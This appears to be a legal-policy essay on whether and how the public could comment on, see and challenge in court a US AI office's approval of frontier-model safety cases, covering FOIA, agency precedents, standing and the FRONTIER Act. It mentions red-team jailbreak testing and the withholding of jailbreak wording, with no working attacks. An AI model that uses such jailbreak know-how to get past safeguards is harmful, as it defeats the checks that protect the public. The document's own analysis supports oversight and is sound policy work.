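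Confidential review still has advantages. Staff can see the full evidence and keep asking questions until they get an answer, which commenters with a redacted file can't do. Staff can also discuss ways to bypass a model's safeguards without revealing them to attackers. A good team of reviewers would probably be better than a comment period at checking whether a particular test was sound.

The case for skipping public comment is weaker when nobody is sure what to test for. AI reviewers lack the century of evidence that drug reviewers can rely on about where harm usually appears. Agency staff and a developer who have worked together for months may share blind spots, and an outside biologist or hospital engineer might think of a danger that neither had considered.

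Risk to bystanders doesn't create a legal right to comment, however, and Congress hasn't treated such risk consistently even within tobacco law. A company also needs the FDA's permission to sell a new cigarette that it doesn't claim is safer. The agency must again consider people who don't smoke, but the statute doesn't require public comment.

Deciding how much danger strangers should have to accept is also different from judging whether one developer's tests were sound. Expertise alone can't settle it, and the limit should be the same for every developer. The office could set that limit by rule after public comment, then review each safety case against it in confidence.

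## How can the public take part when the evidence is secret?

If Congress required public comment on each safety case, the AI office would have to decide how much of it to publish. The public would probably see the developer's main claims and a summary of its test results. A few vetted outsiders might see more if they agreed to keep it secret. Almost nobody outside the office and the developer would see instructions for getting past the model's safeguards. Courts have let agencies withhold security information even from people who had a statutory right to ask for a hearing.

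### What the office could withhold

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but agencies can withhold information under nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company. Exemption 4 would matter most for a safety case, because the developer would supply most of the contents.

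Exemption 4 became much broader in 2019, when the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked for data on how much each of about 321,000 stores took in food stamps. Under the test courts had used since 1974, the government usually had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A trial judge found the evidence of harm speculative and ordered the release, but the Supreme Court rejected the test. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that information is now confidential at least when its owner actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

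A developer could therefore claim confidentiality for an embarrassing test result without showing that a rival could exploit it. A 2016 amendment to FOIA requires agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before withholding information, unless another law already prohibits disclosure.

The closest precedent for a secret safety case concerns the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft, then recertified it once Boeing had modified it. A passengers' group sued for the documents behind that decision, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit let the FAA withhold them. The FAA and Boeing had both promised transparency, but the court found these promises too general to commit them to releasing the documents (Blutstein, 2023, *Court opinion issued June 30, 2023*). *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024)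 uses the Boeing files as an example of company records that could show the public whether a regulator is doing its job.

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, however, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and much other confidential business information unless the law authorizes the disclosure. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can authorize disclosure only if it rests on a power Congress gave the agency. A statute that mentioned only "public comment" would leave the office's staff unsure what they could safely publish, which Congress could avoid by listing the parts of a safety case to publish.

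The office could also state on its application form that it publishes the main claims and test scores. According to the Department of Justice, information doesn't count as confidential if the agency told the company before submission that it would publish the information. But this guidance doesn't bind courts, and it interprets only the word "confidential", so a developer could still argue that a particular testing method was a trade secret.

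FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. If the office's own engineers discovered a jailbreak, Exemption 4 might not cover their report, because it wouldn't have come from outside the government. The office could ask for the report to be classified if it met the legal standard. Otherwise the office would need a statute that qualifies under Exemption 3, and any such statute passed since 2009 has to cite that exemption. A clause that merely allowed the office to withhold harmful information might not be enough.

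### What agencies must disclose when they make rules

Courts have demanded more openness in rulemaking. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the EPA had limited pollution from new cement plants but didn't show manufacturers details of the tests behind the limits until after the rule was final. The D.C. Circuit sent the rule back, saying that an agency shouldn't base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, "is known only to the agency".

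The D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008) applied this principle to redactions. The FCC had allowed companies to send broadband over power lines (BPL), which can interfere with amateur radio. It relied on five studies by its own staff but blacked out parts of them. The headings were still legible, including "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL". The judges read the hidden passages privately and found that they included test analysis and scientific recommendations. They ordered the FCC to release the full studies for comment, because it couldn't rely on the parts it favored and hide the rest. The FCC later released them, according to the League.

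That decision would help someone who suspected the office of publishing only a model's good results. It would help less in getting trade secrets or jailbreaks disclosed. The court noted that the FCC had given no reason for keeping the passages confidential except that they were internal staff work.

The D.C. Circuit's *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023) involved more sensitive records. The commission had effectively banned cords on custom-made blinds after finding at least 209 cases since 2009 in which children had strangled or nearly strangled. It withheld the individual reports to protect the families' privacy. The court struck down the rule, partly because the commission could have blacked out the private details and published the rest. An AI office making a rule would probably have to go through a test report line by line in the same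 way, though it would have a stronger reason to withhold trade secrets.

A challenger must also show that the missing information mattered. In the blinds case, the manufacturers did this by pointing to doubts they had already raised about the data. That is harder for a challenger who doesn't know what the agency withheld. Perkins Coie's *NEPA Violations Did Not Undermine Validity of EIS* describes a 2017 case in which the Navy blacked out three entire appendices to its environmental study of a wharf for servicing nuclear missiles. The Ninth Circuit held that the Navy had disclosed too little, but that the mistake was harmless because more disclosure wouldn't have improved public participation or changed the decision.

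The disclosure duty may not last. In the power line case, Judge Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, accepted it only because precedent bound him. He wrote that nothing in the text of section 553 requires agencies to disclose their data, and that the duty conflicts with *Vermont Yankee*, which stopped courts from inventing procedures for agencies. The majority replied that it was interpreting the notice and comment requirements Congress had written.

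The duty to disclose comes from section 553, so it doesn't extend to an order approving a safety case. The LTV pension case showed that the APA doesn't give even the company concerned a right to see the evidence in an informal adjudication. If the AI statute required "public comment" on approvals, an advocacy group could argue that the phrase imposes the same duty to disclose as in rulemaking. That is a sensible reading, since people can't say much about evidence they haven't seen, but a judge who shared Kavanaugh's doubts might reject it.

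### How agencies give some outsiders access

Several agencies avoid the choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing by showing sensitive material to a few people under strict conditions.

The NRC has traditionally included an order with its hearing notices explaining how to request restricted information. Someone who might challenge a license has ten days to apply and must describe how the license could harm them and why the public version of the application isn't enough to write a contention. NRC staff then have about ten days to decide whether the person is likely to have standing and needs the information. If the material is commercially sensitive, the person can usually read it after signing a nondisclosure agreement or accepting a protective order.

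Safeguards information, which describes how nuclear sites defend themselves against attack, is harder to get. Anyone requesting it must show a "need to know" it for a particular contention and have the technical skill to use it. They must also give their fingerprints, pass a background check and store the documents securely. They then usually have 25 days to file contentions based on what they have read. If the NRC refuses access, they can ask a hearing officer to review the refusal. When a hearing reaches restricted material, the board closes the session to everyone without access.

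The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission lets outsiders request engineering details that could help someone attack the power grid, even though Congress exempted those details from FOIA in 2015. Companies file a public version and a restricted version of each document. An outsider who wants the restricted version must tell the commission who they are, why they need it and how they will use it, and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The commission notifies the company and weighs the person's need against the sensitivity of the material. Someone who has applied to join the case can ask the company directly, and the company normally has to provide the document once they have signed an agreement.

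When the government investigates unfairly cheap imports, companies have to reveal their prices and costs. Lawyers and consultants for the other side can read these figures under a protective order but can't share them with their clients. Anyone who leaks them can lose the right to practise before the agency for up to seven years. Each company must also file a public summary that gives a reasonable understanding of what it has kept confidential.

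The FCC uses similar orders when it reviews telecoms mergers, which usually involve transferring licenses. Anyone can comment on the merger, but only outside lawyers and experts who play no part in a competitor's business decisions can see the most sensitive documents. They file their full comments with the FCC and a redacted version for the public. This is the closest of these schemes to public comment on a safety case.

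Giving outsiders even limited access to secret evidence can break the law if the agency doesn't justify it. In *CBS Corp. v. FCC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit stopped the FCC from showing television companies' contracts to the lawyers and experts in a merger review because the agency hadn't adequately explained why they needed them. An AI developer could raise the same objection if the office planned to show outsiders its full test records.

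### The Diablo Canyon cases

Two cases about a nuclear plant in California tested whether an agency's need for secrecy can defeat a right to be heard. In December 2001, Pacific Gas & Electric applied to store used fuel in up to 140 steel and concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon plant. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, asked for a hearing and wanted the NRC to study the effects of a terrorist attack on the casks. The NRC refused to consider the subject, partly because environmental review is a public process and therefore, it said, the wrong place to discuss sensitive security issues.

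The Ninth Circuit rejected this reason in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). It accepted that security might require changes to the usual procedure, but not that security excused the agency from the review. Even if the public couldn't see the results, the Commission hadn't explained why it wouldn't "hear and consider the information" that the group wanted to contribute.

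The NRC then carried out the study. It used intelligence reports to pick attack scenarios, which it kept secret, and concluded that the nearest resident would probably receive a radiation dose well below 5 rem, the yearly limit for nuclear workers. The group asked for a closed hearing in which its lawyer and its expert could see the restricted documents. The NRC refused, saying that the risks outweighed any benefit, even under a protective order. But it ordered its staff to list the documents they had relied on, and let the group dispute the reasons for withholding them.

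This time the group lost. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that neither NEPA nor the Atomic Energy Act requires a closed hearing. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't specify what a hearing must contain. The court accepted that the lawyer and expert might have had the right security clearances and that the NRC might have had procedures for a closed session, but it still let the NRC decide whether to hold one.

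The group had little information to support its main technical argument. It feared that attackers could set fire to the metal cladding around the fuel and spread radioactive material over a wide area. It couldn't check whether the NRC had studied such a fire, so it inferred from the low dose estimate that the NRC hadn't. NRC staff replied that they knew about the scenario and that it didn't change their conclusion. The court accepted this assurance, although it doubted the NRC's separate claim that holding a hearing on different attack scenarios would be impractical.

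The 2011 decision is a limited precedent because the group hadn't disputed that FOIA exempted the documents, and the court gave the NRC wide freedom to design its hearings. But if an AI statute promised only "a hearing", the office could rely on the decision to refuse access to jailbreak details. Its legal position would be much weaker if it refused to read a jailbreak report from an outsider. Congress could prevent the office from refusing access by writing that parties "shall have access to restricted evidence under a protective order".

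### Who could see each part of a safety case

Alder is the developer whose experts spent 200 hours trying to get past its model's safeguards. If the AI statute required comment and let the office restrict access to sensitive material, the office could reasonably divide Alder's safety case like this.

| Part of the safety case | General public | Vetted outsiders under a protective order |
|---|---|---|
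| Headline claim | All of it | All of it |
| Test results | Methods, scores and known weaknesses | Full records, without working attacks |
| Jailbreak details | How many, how serious and whether Alder fixed them | Perhaps a few experts, on the office's premises |
| Model weights | Nothing | Nothing |

Alder's main claim might be that its safeguards stop attackers from getting serious help with a weapon. Alder would have trouble calling this a secret, since it would presumably tell its customers the same thing. The office should also publish any promises Alder must keep as a condition of approval, as with the farms' manure plans.

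The test results need more care. The public version might show that ten experts took part, that two got past the safeguards, and what kinds of request the model then answered. A statistician could object from this alone that ten people are too few. The full records would show how each expert spent the time, which might reveal that most of them tried the same approach. The records might also reveal how Alder's safeguards work, so the office would have good reason to show them only to people under a protective order. The office could say what kind of information it had blacked out and why, as California's frontier AI law already requires developers to do.

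Jailbreak details include the exact wording that got past the safeguards. Publishing them before Alder had fixed the problem would help attackers, and the same wording might work on other companies' models. But an outside expert who saw them could check whether Alder had fixed the underlying weakness or had only blocked one phrase. The office might let a few experts read the details on its own computers. It could publish some of them later if the attack no longer worked on any widely used model.

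People can comment on the safety case without a copy of the weights. Vetted experts and the office's staff could test the model on Alder's servers. This would also avoid a legal risk. FOIA covers only records that an agency has, so nobody could request the weights from the office if it never took a copy.

### What a vetted few can't replace

If only vetted representatives could comment on the restricted material, an advocacy group's lawyer might learn of a serious flaw in Alder's tests but be unable to tell the group. The group would have to decide whether to keep fighting, and how much to spend, without knowing how strong its case was. Companies in trade disputes accept this because they can afford specialist lawyers and have a lot of money at stake, but a small charity might give up.

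The office would also hear from fewer kinds of people. The NRC can predict fairly well which skills matter for a reactor, but the most useful comment on an AI model might come from an amateur who enjoys breaking chatbots. Such people wouldn't know they had anything to add until they saw the evidence, and under a "need to know" test they would have to explain in advance why they need it. Foreign researchers might fail a background check. Some independent experts would refuse to sign, since a developer could later accuse them of using its secrets in their own research.

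The public would have to judge the process from redacted comments and answers. If a vetted expert warned of a weakness and the office dismissed the warning, both the warning and the office's reply might be blacked out. The office could at least let its vetted experts say publicly whether they thought the tests were sound, after checking that their statements revealed nothing dangerous.

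## Who could challenge an approval in court?

If the AI office approved a model without the comment period its statute required, the approval would stand until someone persuaded a court to set it aside. The developer wouldn't sue, because it got what it wanted. Most members of the public couldn't sue, because federal courts hear only people who can show that a decision hurts them personally. A rival developer would probably have the best chance. So even if Congress clearly wrote a right to comment into the law, there might be hardly anyone able to enforce it.

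### Injury, cause and remedy

To have standing, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. It must also show that the challenged decision caused the injury and that a court ruling would probably help.

The leading case on standing to sue is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Federal agencies have to check whether their projects threaten endangered species, and an environmental group challenged a new rule that excused them from checking projects in foreign countries. Two of its members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and hoped to go back. The Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing, partly because the two members had no definite plans to return. It added that standing is ordinarily "substantially more difficult" to establish when a plaintiff objects to how the government regulates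 somebody else. Anyone other than the developer who challenges the approval of a safety case would face that difficulty.

### Four possible plaintiffs

Suppose the office has approved Alder's model, and a schoolteacher who read the public version of the safety case fears that someone will use the model to make a weapon. Her lawsuit would probably fail under *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would intercept their calls to people abroad. The Court ruled against them five to four, because a future injury must be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on a chain of guesses about what officials and judges would do. The money they had spent to avoid surveillance didn't count either, because they had chosen to spend it.

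The teacher's claim depends on more guesses. A criminal would have to choose Alder's model, get past its safeguards, carry out an attack and harm her in particular. The Court sometimes accepts a "substantial risk" of harm instead of near certainty, but she would struggle to show that too.

A safety organization would know more about the model than the teacher, but expertise doesn't give it standing. The closest precedent is *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion challenged FDA decisions that made mifepristone easier to get. The plaintiffs didn't prescribe or take the drug. The doctors said they might have to treat women who suffered complications, and the groups said they had spent money studying the drug and campaigning against it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing. Federal law already protected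 the doctors from having to take part in abortions, and a group "cannot spend its way into standing". The Court also rejected the argument that the plaintiffs must have standing because otherwise nobody could challenge the FDA's decisions.

The organization could still sue on behalf of a member who has standing. A hospital that criminals had already attacked with help from Alder's previous model would be a much better plaintiff than the teacher, especially if its security staff could show that the new model made a similar attack easier. The office would reply that the criminals, not the approval, would cause the harm. Courts accept harm caused by other people if their behaviour is predictable, so the hospital would need good evidence about what attackers were likely to do.

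If the statute said that every safety case "shall be available to the public" and the office withheld one, the organization might also sue for the document. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information they believed a lobbying group had to disclose. But if the organization won, it might get only the safety case, and the approval could stay in force.

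Birch, the rival developer, has a simpler injury because it could lose customers to Alder. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the EPA had approved California rules that required carmakers to sell more electric vehicles, and fuel producers sued. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because the producers hadn't shown that carmakers would behave differently without the rules. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. It thought common sense was enough to conclude that people would probably buy more petrol cars, and therefore more fuel, without the rules.

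*Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) applies similar reasoning to licenses that let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Dong argues that American AI companies could challenge the licenses because the chips would strengthen their Chinese competitors, and that a trade association could sue if at least one of its members could. This is an advocate's argument, not a court ruling. But Birch's injury would be more direct than those companies' injury, because the office would have approved a competing product.

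Birch would also have to show that its interests are at least arguably among those the AI statute protects. This test is usually easy to pass, but in 1989 the D.C. Circuit turned away waste treatment companies whose main reason for wanting stricter pollution rules was that the rules would bring them business. Birch could argue that Congress wanted to stop developers from competing by cutting safety tests. Birch might still decide not to sue, since it will want the office to be lenient with its own next model.

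The fourth plaintiff, a retired biologist, couldn't sue merely because she lost her chance to comment. The statute required 30 days for comment, but the office approved Alder's model after five, before she had sent in her objections. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged the Forest Service for exempting small timber sales and fire recovery projects from notice, comment and appeal. The groups settled their dispute over the one project that clearly affected a named member. The Supreme Court then dismissed the rest of the challenge 5–4, holding that losing a procedural right isn't enough "without some concrete interest that is affected by the deprivation".

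The biologist would therefore probably lose, even if her objections were excellent. But the missing comment period would help the hospital or Birch. In *Lujan*'s example, someone who lives next to the site of a proposed dam can sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would stop the dam or that construction will start soon. Similarly, the hospital wouldn't have to prove that its comment would have changed the office's decision.

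Congress couldn't solve the biologist's problem by letting "any person" sue. The Endangered Species Act already said that when the Court decided *Lujan*.

### Does a small chance of catastrophe count?

The teacher could argue that the harm would be so large that even a small risk of it is an injury. The D.C. Circuit gave this view some support in *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), a case about wildfires, when it said that the more drastic the harm, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff needs to show. The Supreme Court also wrote in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case about climate change, that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". But Massachusetts was already losing coastline, and the Court gave it special treatment because it was a state.

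In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit accepted a statistical risk of harm as an injury. The EPA had allowed some continued use of a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Each person's lifetime risk of getting non-fatal skin cancer as a result was only about one in 200,000, but the Council had nearly half a million members, so it could expect two to four of them to get it. A year later, in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA*, a case about tyre pressure warnings, the same court set a stricter test, requiring both the increase in risk and the resulting chance of harm to be substantial.

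Rough arithmetic shows how these tests might apply to AI. Suppose a model had a one in ten million chance each year of causing a disaster, the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, and the disaster would kill 1,000 of about 340 million Americans at random. Each person's risk would be about one in 3.4 trillion a year. No court would call that substantial. But if an expert credibly estimated a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that killed a million Americans, each person's yearly risk would be about one in 34,000, much higher than in the pesticide case.

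Even then, the AI example differs from the environmental group's case, in which at least one member was very likely to get skin cancer. In the AI example, there is a 99 per cent chance each year that no member gets hurt, however many members the group has. A judge following *Public Citizen* could say that this isn't a substantial probability of harm, while a judge following *Mountain States* could say that a million deaths would be severe enough to make up for the low probability. *Public Citizen* is the more recent and more demanding precedent, so the teacher would probably still lose.

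Her biggest practical difficulty would be finding a credible numerical estimate of expected harm. The developer might supply one, since Clymer and colleagues' example safety case includes one. If the office approved a model despite a worrying estimate, opponents of the approval could cite it in court. The office would answer that only the extra risk from this approval matters, and that attackers could get much the same help from models already on the market.

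### When only a party can sue

A statute's wording can prevent a plaintiff with an obvious injury from suing. The law on challenging NRC licenses lets a "party aggrieved" by a final order go to an appeals court. In 2021, the NRC licensed a company to store used nuclear fuel in west Texas for 40 years. Texas had objected in comments on the draft environmental study but hadn't asked to join the licensing case. Fasken, a company with land and oil interests in the area, had asked to join, but the NRC refused. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, cancelled the license at the request of Texas and Fasken.

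In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed that decision, six votes to three. It held that sending comments hadn't made Texas a party. Fasken could challenge only the NRC's refusal to admit it as a party, and it had already lost that challenge in the D.C. Circuit. The Court therefore didn't decide whether the NRC had the power to license the site. Texas and Fasken had also argued that courts can always step in when an agency exceeds its powers. The Court rejected that argument and said such claims rarely succeed.

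The three dissenting justices thought both challengers had participated enough to count as parties. Under the majority's view, whether someone can challenge a license later depends largely on whether they were admitted to the licensing case, so Waterkeeper had another reason to fight for admission to the Long Mott case in Texas.

If Congress copied the words "party aggrieved" into the AI statute and let the office decide applications informally, Alder might be the only party, in which case nobody else could challenge its approval. Commenters might still be able to challenge the office's general rules, because appeals courts have long treated people who comment on a rule as parties to the rulemaking. But an approval is an order, so commenters couldn't count on being treated as parties to it.

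If the statute didn't mention lawsuits, the APA would let anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" sue. Congress could get a similar result by writing that "any person who submitted a comment, or whom the office denied the chance to comment, may seek review". The plaintiff would still need a concrete injury, but wouldn't first have to be admitted to the proceeding.

### What a court would review

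The APA lets courts review an agency's final actions, which are those that complete its decision-making and have legal consequences. An approval qualifies because it makes deployment legal, but a request to Alder for more test results wouldn't.

The office's refusal to revoke an approval might be much harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it hadn't approved for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless the statute limits the agency's discretion. An outsider who discovered a danger after the approval might therefore be unable to challenge the office's inaction in court, unless the statute specified when the office must act.

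A court normally looks only at the evidence the agency had when it decided. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a federal official had refused permission for a new bank in South Carolina with little explanation. The Supreme Court said the trial court should review the existing record rather than hold its own hearing, and send the decision back if the record didn't support it. A comment period on an AI approval therefore also lets others add evidence that a court can later consider. If the office hears only from Alder, the record will contain mostly Alder's evidence. If the hospital submits its own evidence on time, the office has to address it, and a court can check whether it did.

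The court would ask whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". An agency fails this test if it considers factors Congress didn't want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The office would probably lose if it approved Alder's model without mentioning a test in which every expert got past the safeguards.

But a judge wouldn't decide whether the model was safe. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the NRC's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Court said judges must be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". A challenger whose only objection was that Alder's experts needed 300 hours instead of 200 would be unlikely to win.

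Courts do not always defer to the government, even in national security cases. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), a drone maker challenged its place on a list of Chinese military companies. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court rejected the company's due process claim but ruled for it on its arbitrary and capricious claim.

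If the office skipped a required comment period, a court would usually vacate the approval, which would bring back the ban on deployment until the office took comments and decided again. The office could argue that its mistake was harmless, but a complete failure to take comments is hard to excuse that way. A court can also send a decision back without vacating it, after weighing the seriousness of the mistake against the disruption that vacating would cause. The D.C. Circuit did this in August 2026 in the case of Hesai, another company on the Chinese military list, which hadn't received proper notice. An AI developer would probably ask for the same treatment if millions of customers depended on its model.

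### Lawsuits against restrictions

Companies that challenge restrictions usually have little trouble establishing standing. They can point to lost sales, and under *Lujan*, a person whom the government directly regulates can ordinarily sue. The AI office would therefore have more reason to worry about lawsuits when it refused a model than when it approved one.

Legion LegalTech suffered this kind of injury. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, and they couldn't do their jobs after the June 12 letter led Anthropic to shut the models off, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On June 23, 2026, Legion sued in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the directive.

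Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export control law, emergency powers law and the APA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It also argued that the models were "informational materials", which emergency powers law protects from some controls (Harvard Law Review).

The APA claim faced an extra obstacle because Congress has exempted export controls from review under that Act. Dong points out that courts can still hear constitutional claims and allegations that the agency violated a clear statutory prohibition.

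No court decided whether Legion was right. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, and Legion then dropped its case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

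Anthropic got a ruling in a separate dispute with the Department of War, the name the Defense Department now uses. The department wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that military contractors could no longer do any business with it.

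On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic, without a trial, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She held that the government had violated due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and taking away its right to compete for government work without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. The government hadn't shown an emergency that justified skipping those steps. A chance to respond would also have let Anthropic correct a basic misunderstanding. The department feared that the company might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation, but Anthropic had no access to the models once the department had deployed them.

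The judge also found several violations of the APA. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. His announcement was still a final action, because it was unqualified and took effect immediately. The supply chain law covered hidden sabotage by an adversary, not a public disagreement over contract terms. The law also required the department to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the record showed that it had seriously done so.

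The stated reasons also looked like a pretext. Hegseth ordered the designation one business day before officials prepared the four-page memo justifying it. The day after the designation became final, the memo's author emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The judge also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

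The judgment is a less secure precedent than it seemed in August. The department had also designated Anthropic under a second supply chain law, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in the D.C. Circuit. On September 25, the court upheld the designation over one judge's dissent, finding no violation of due process or the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government's appeal against an earlier order in the California case was also unresolved in October.

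Legion wanted the government to lift a restriction on a model, and Anthropic wanted to keep its right to work for the government and its contractors. Neither case concerned an agency's decision to accept a safety case or lift a ban on deployment. A safety organization that opposed Alder's approval couldn't use Anthropic's due process argument, because the approval wouldn't take away any of the organization's rights.

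The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear Anthropic's case quickly, but still took 200 days to decide it. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, although Anthropic said it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Someone challenging an approval over a small risk of future harm would probably find it even harder to get a suspension. If Alder replaced the model before the court ruled, the court might dismiss the challenge as moot.

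## What would US frontier AI laws, enacted and proposed, require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but none requires the government to approve a safety case, so there is no approval for the public to comment on. Congress is considering stronger bills. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, and each approval would be an order under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The FRONTIER Act would require public comment on general regulations but let developers release models without approval.

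Any of these bills that hasn't passed by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The FRONTIER Act's regulations

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) traces the bill to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

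The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would assign most duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations. One would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and another would govern the licensing of independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that would assess the largest developers. The third would define how big a change to a model or framework must be to trigger further duties.

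Section 3(a) of the bill requires every regulation to follow section 553 of the APA. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* calls this "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". This requirement mostly repeats what the APA would require anyway. Because it refers to section 553 as a whole, the Under Secretary could probably still use that section's exceptions. The 180-day deadline allows a 30-day comment period but leaves little time to answer the comments. Courts have generally been reluctant to accept a deadline alone as good cause for skipping notice and comment.

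The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers. A commenter who thought the law missed a dangerous small model would have to persuade Congress to change it.

### Releasing a model under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose Alder, the developer in the earlier examples, finishes a new model. Under the July text, Alder must publish a report before or when it releases the model, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone to read the report. The report must cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and the results of Alder's assessments of catastrophic risk.

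The report must also include a way for individuals to contact Alder. A biologist could use it to point out a flaw in the risk assessment, but the bill doesn't require Alder to reply, and the model may already be on sale.

Large developers would also have to register. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or deploying a frontier model. The APA's definition of a license includes a "registration", but this statement would cover only the company's names, offices, owners and contact people. The Under Secretary would have no power to reject it on safety grounds, so registration wouldn't involve a safety decision on which the public could comment.

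### Who would choose the safety tests?

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would assess whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very open, because two reasonable people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits are worth the risk.

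Much of the detail would come from the IVOs. To get a license, an IVO must submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate. If an IVO proposed 200 hours of attempts to break a model's safeguards, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether 200 hours was enough for every developer that hired that IVO.

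That decision would be an order, because it grants a license to one applicant. The Under Secretary would have to take comment on the minimum requirements for assessments, but not on the plan that turned those requirements into tests. If the regulations were vague, most of the important choices would be made in documents that the public had no right to comment on. The Under Secretary could avoid this by putting the main tests in the regulations.

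Expert panels would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking IVO licenses. Outsiders might have a limited chance to comment to these panels, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires panels that advise agencies to meet in public and accept written statements. However, the Act exempts panels made up entirely of federal employees and lets agencies close meetings on sensitive subjects. The panels would also be advising on the auditors, not on particular models.

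### Published reports and secret ones

An IVO would report on each of these developers at least every six months. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. If Alder released a model just after one report, the public might wait about seven months to see the next one.

Developers could redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, among other things, but only as far as reasonably necessary. They would have to describe what they removed and why. The Under Secretary could review a redaction that seemed too broad, but only at the request of a federal official or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, so a journalist could not request a review directly.

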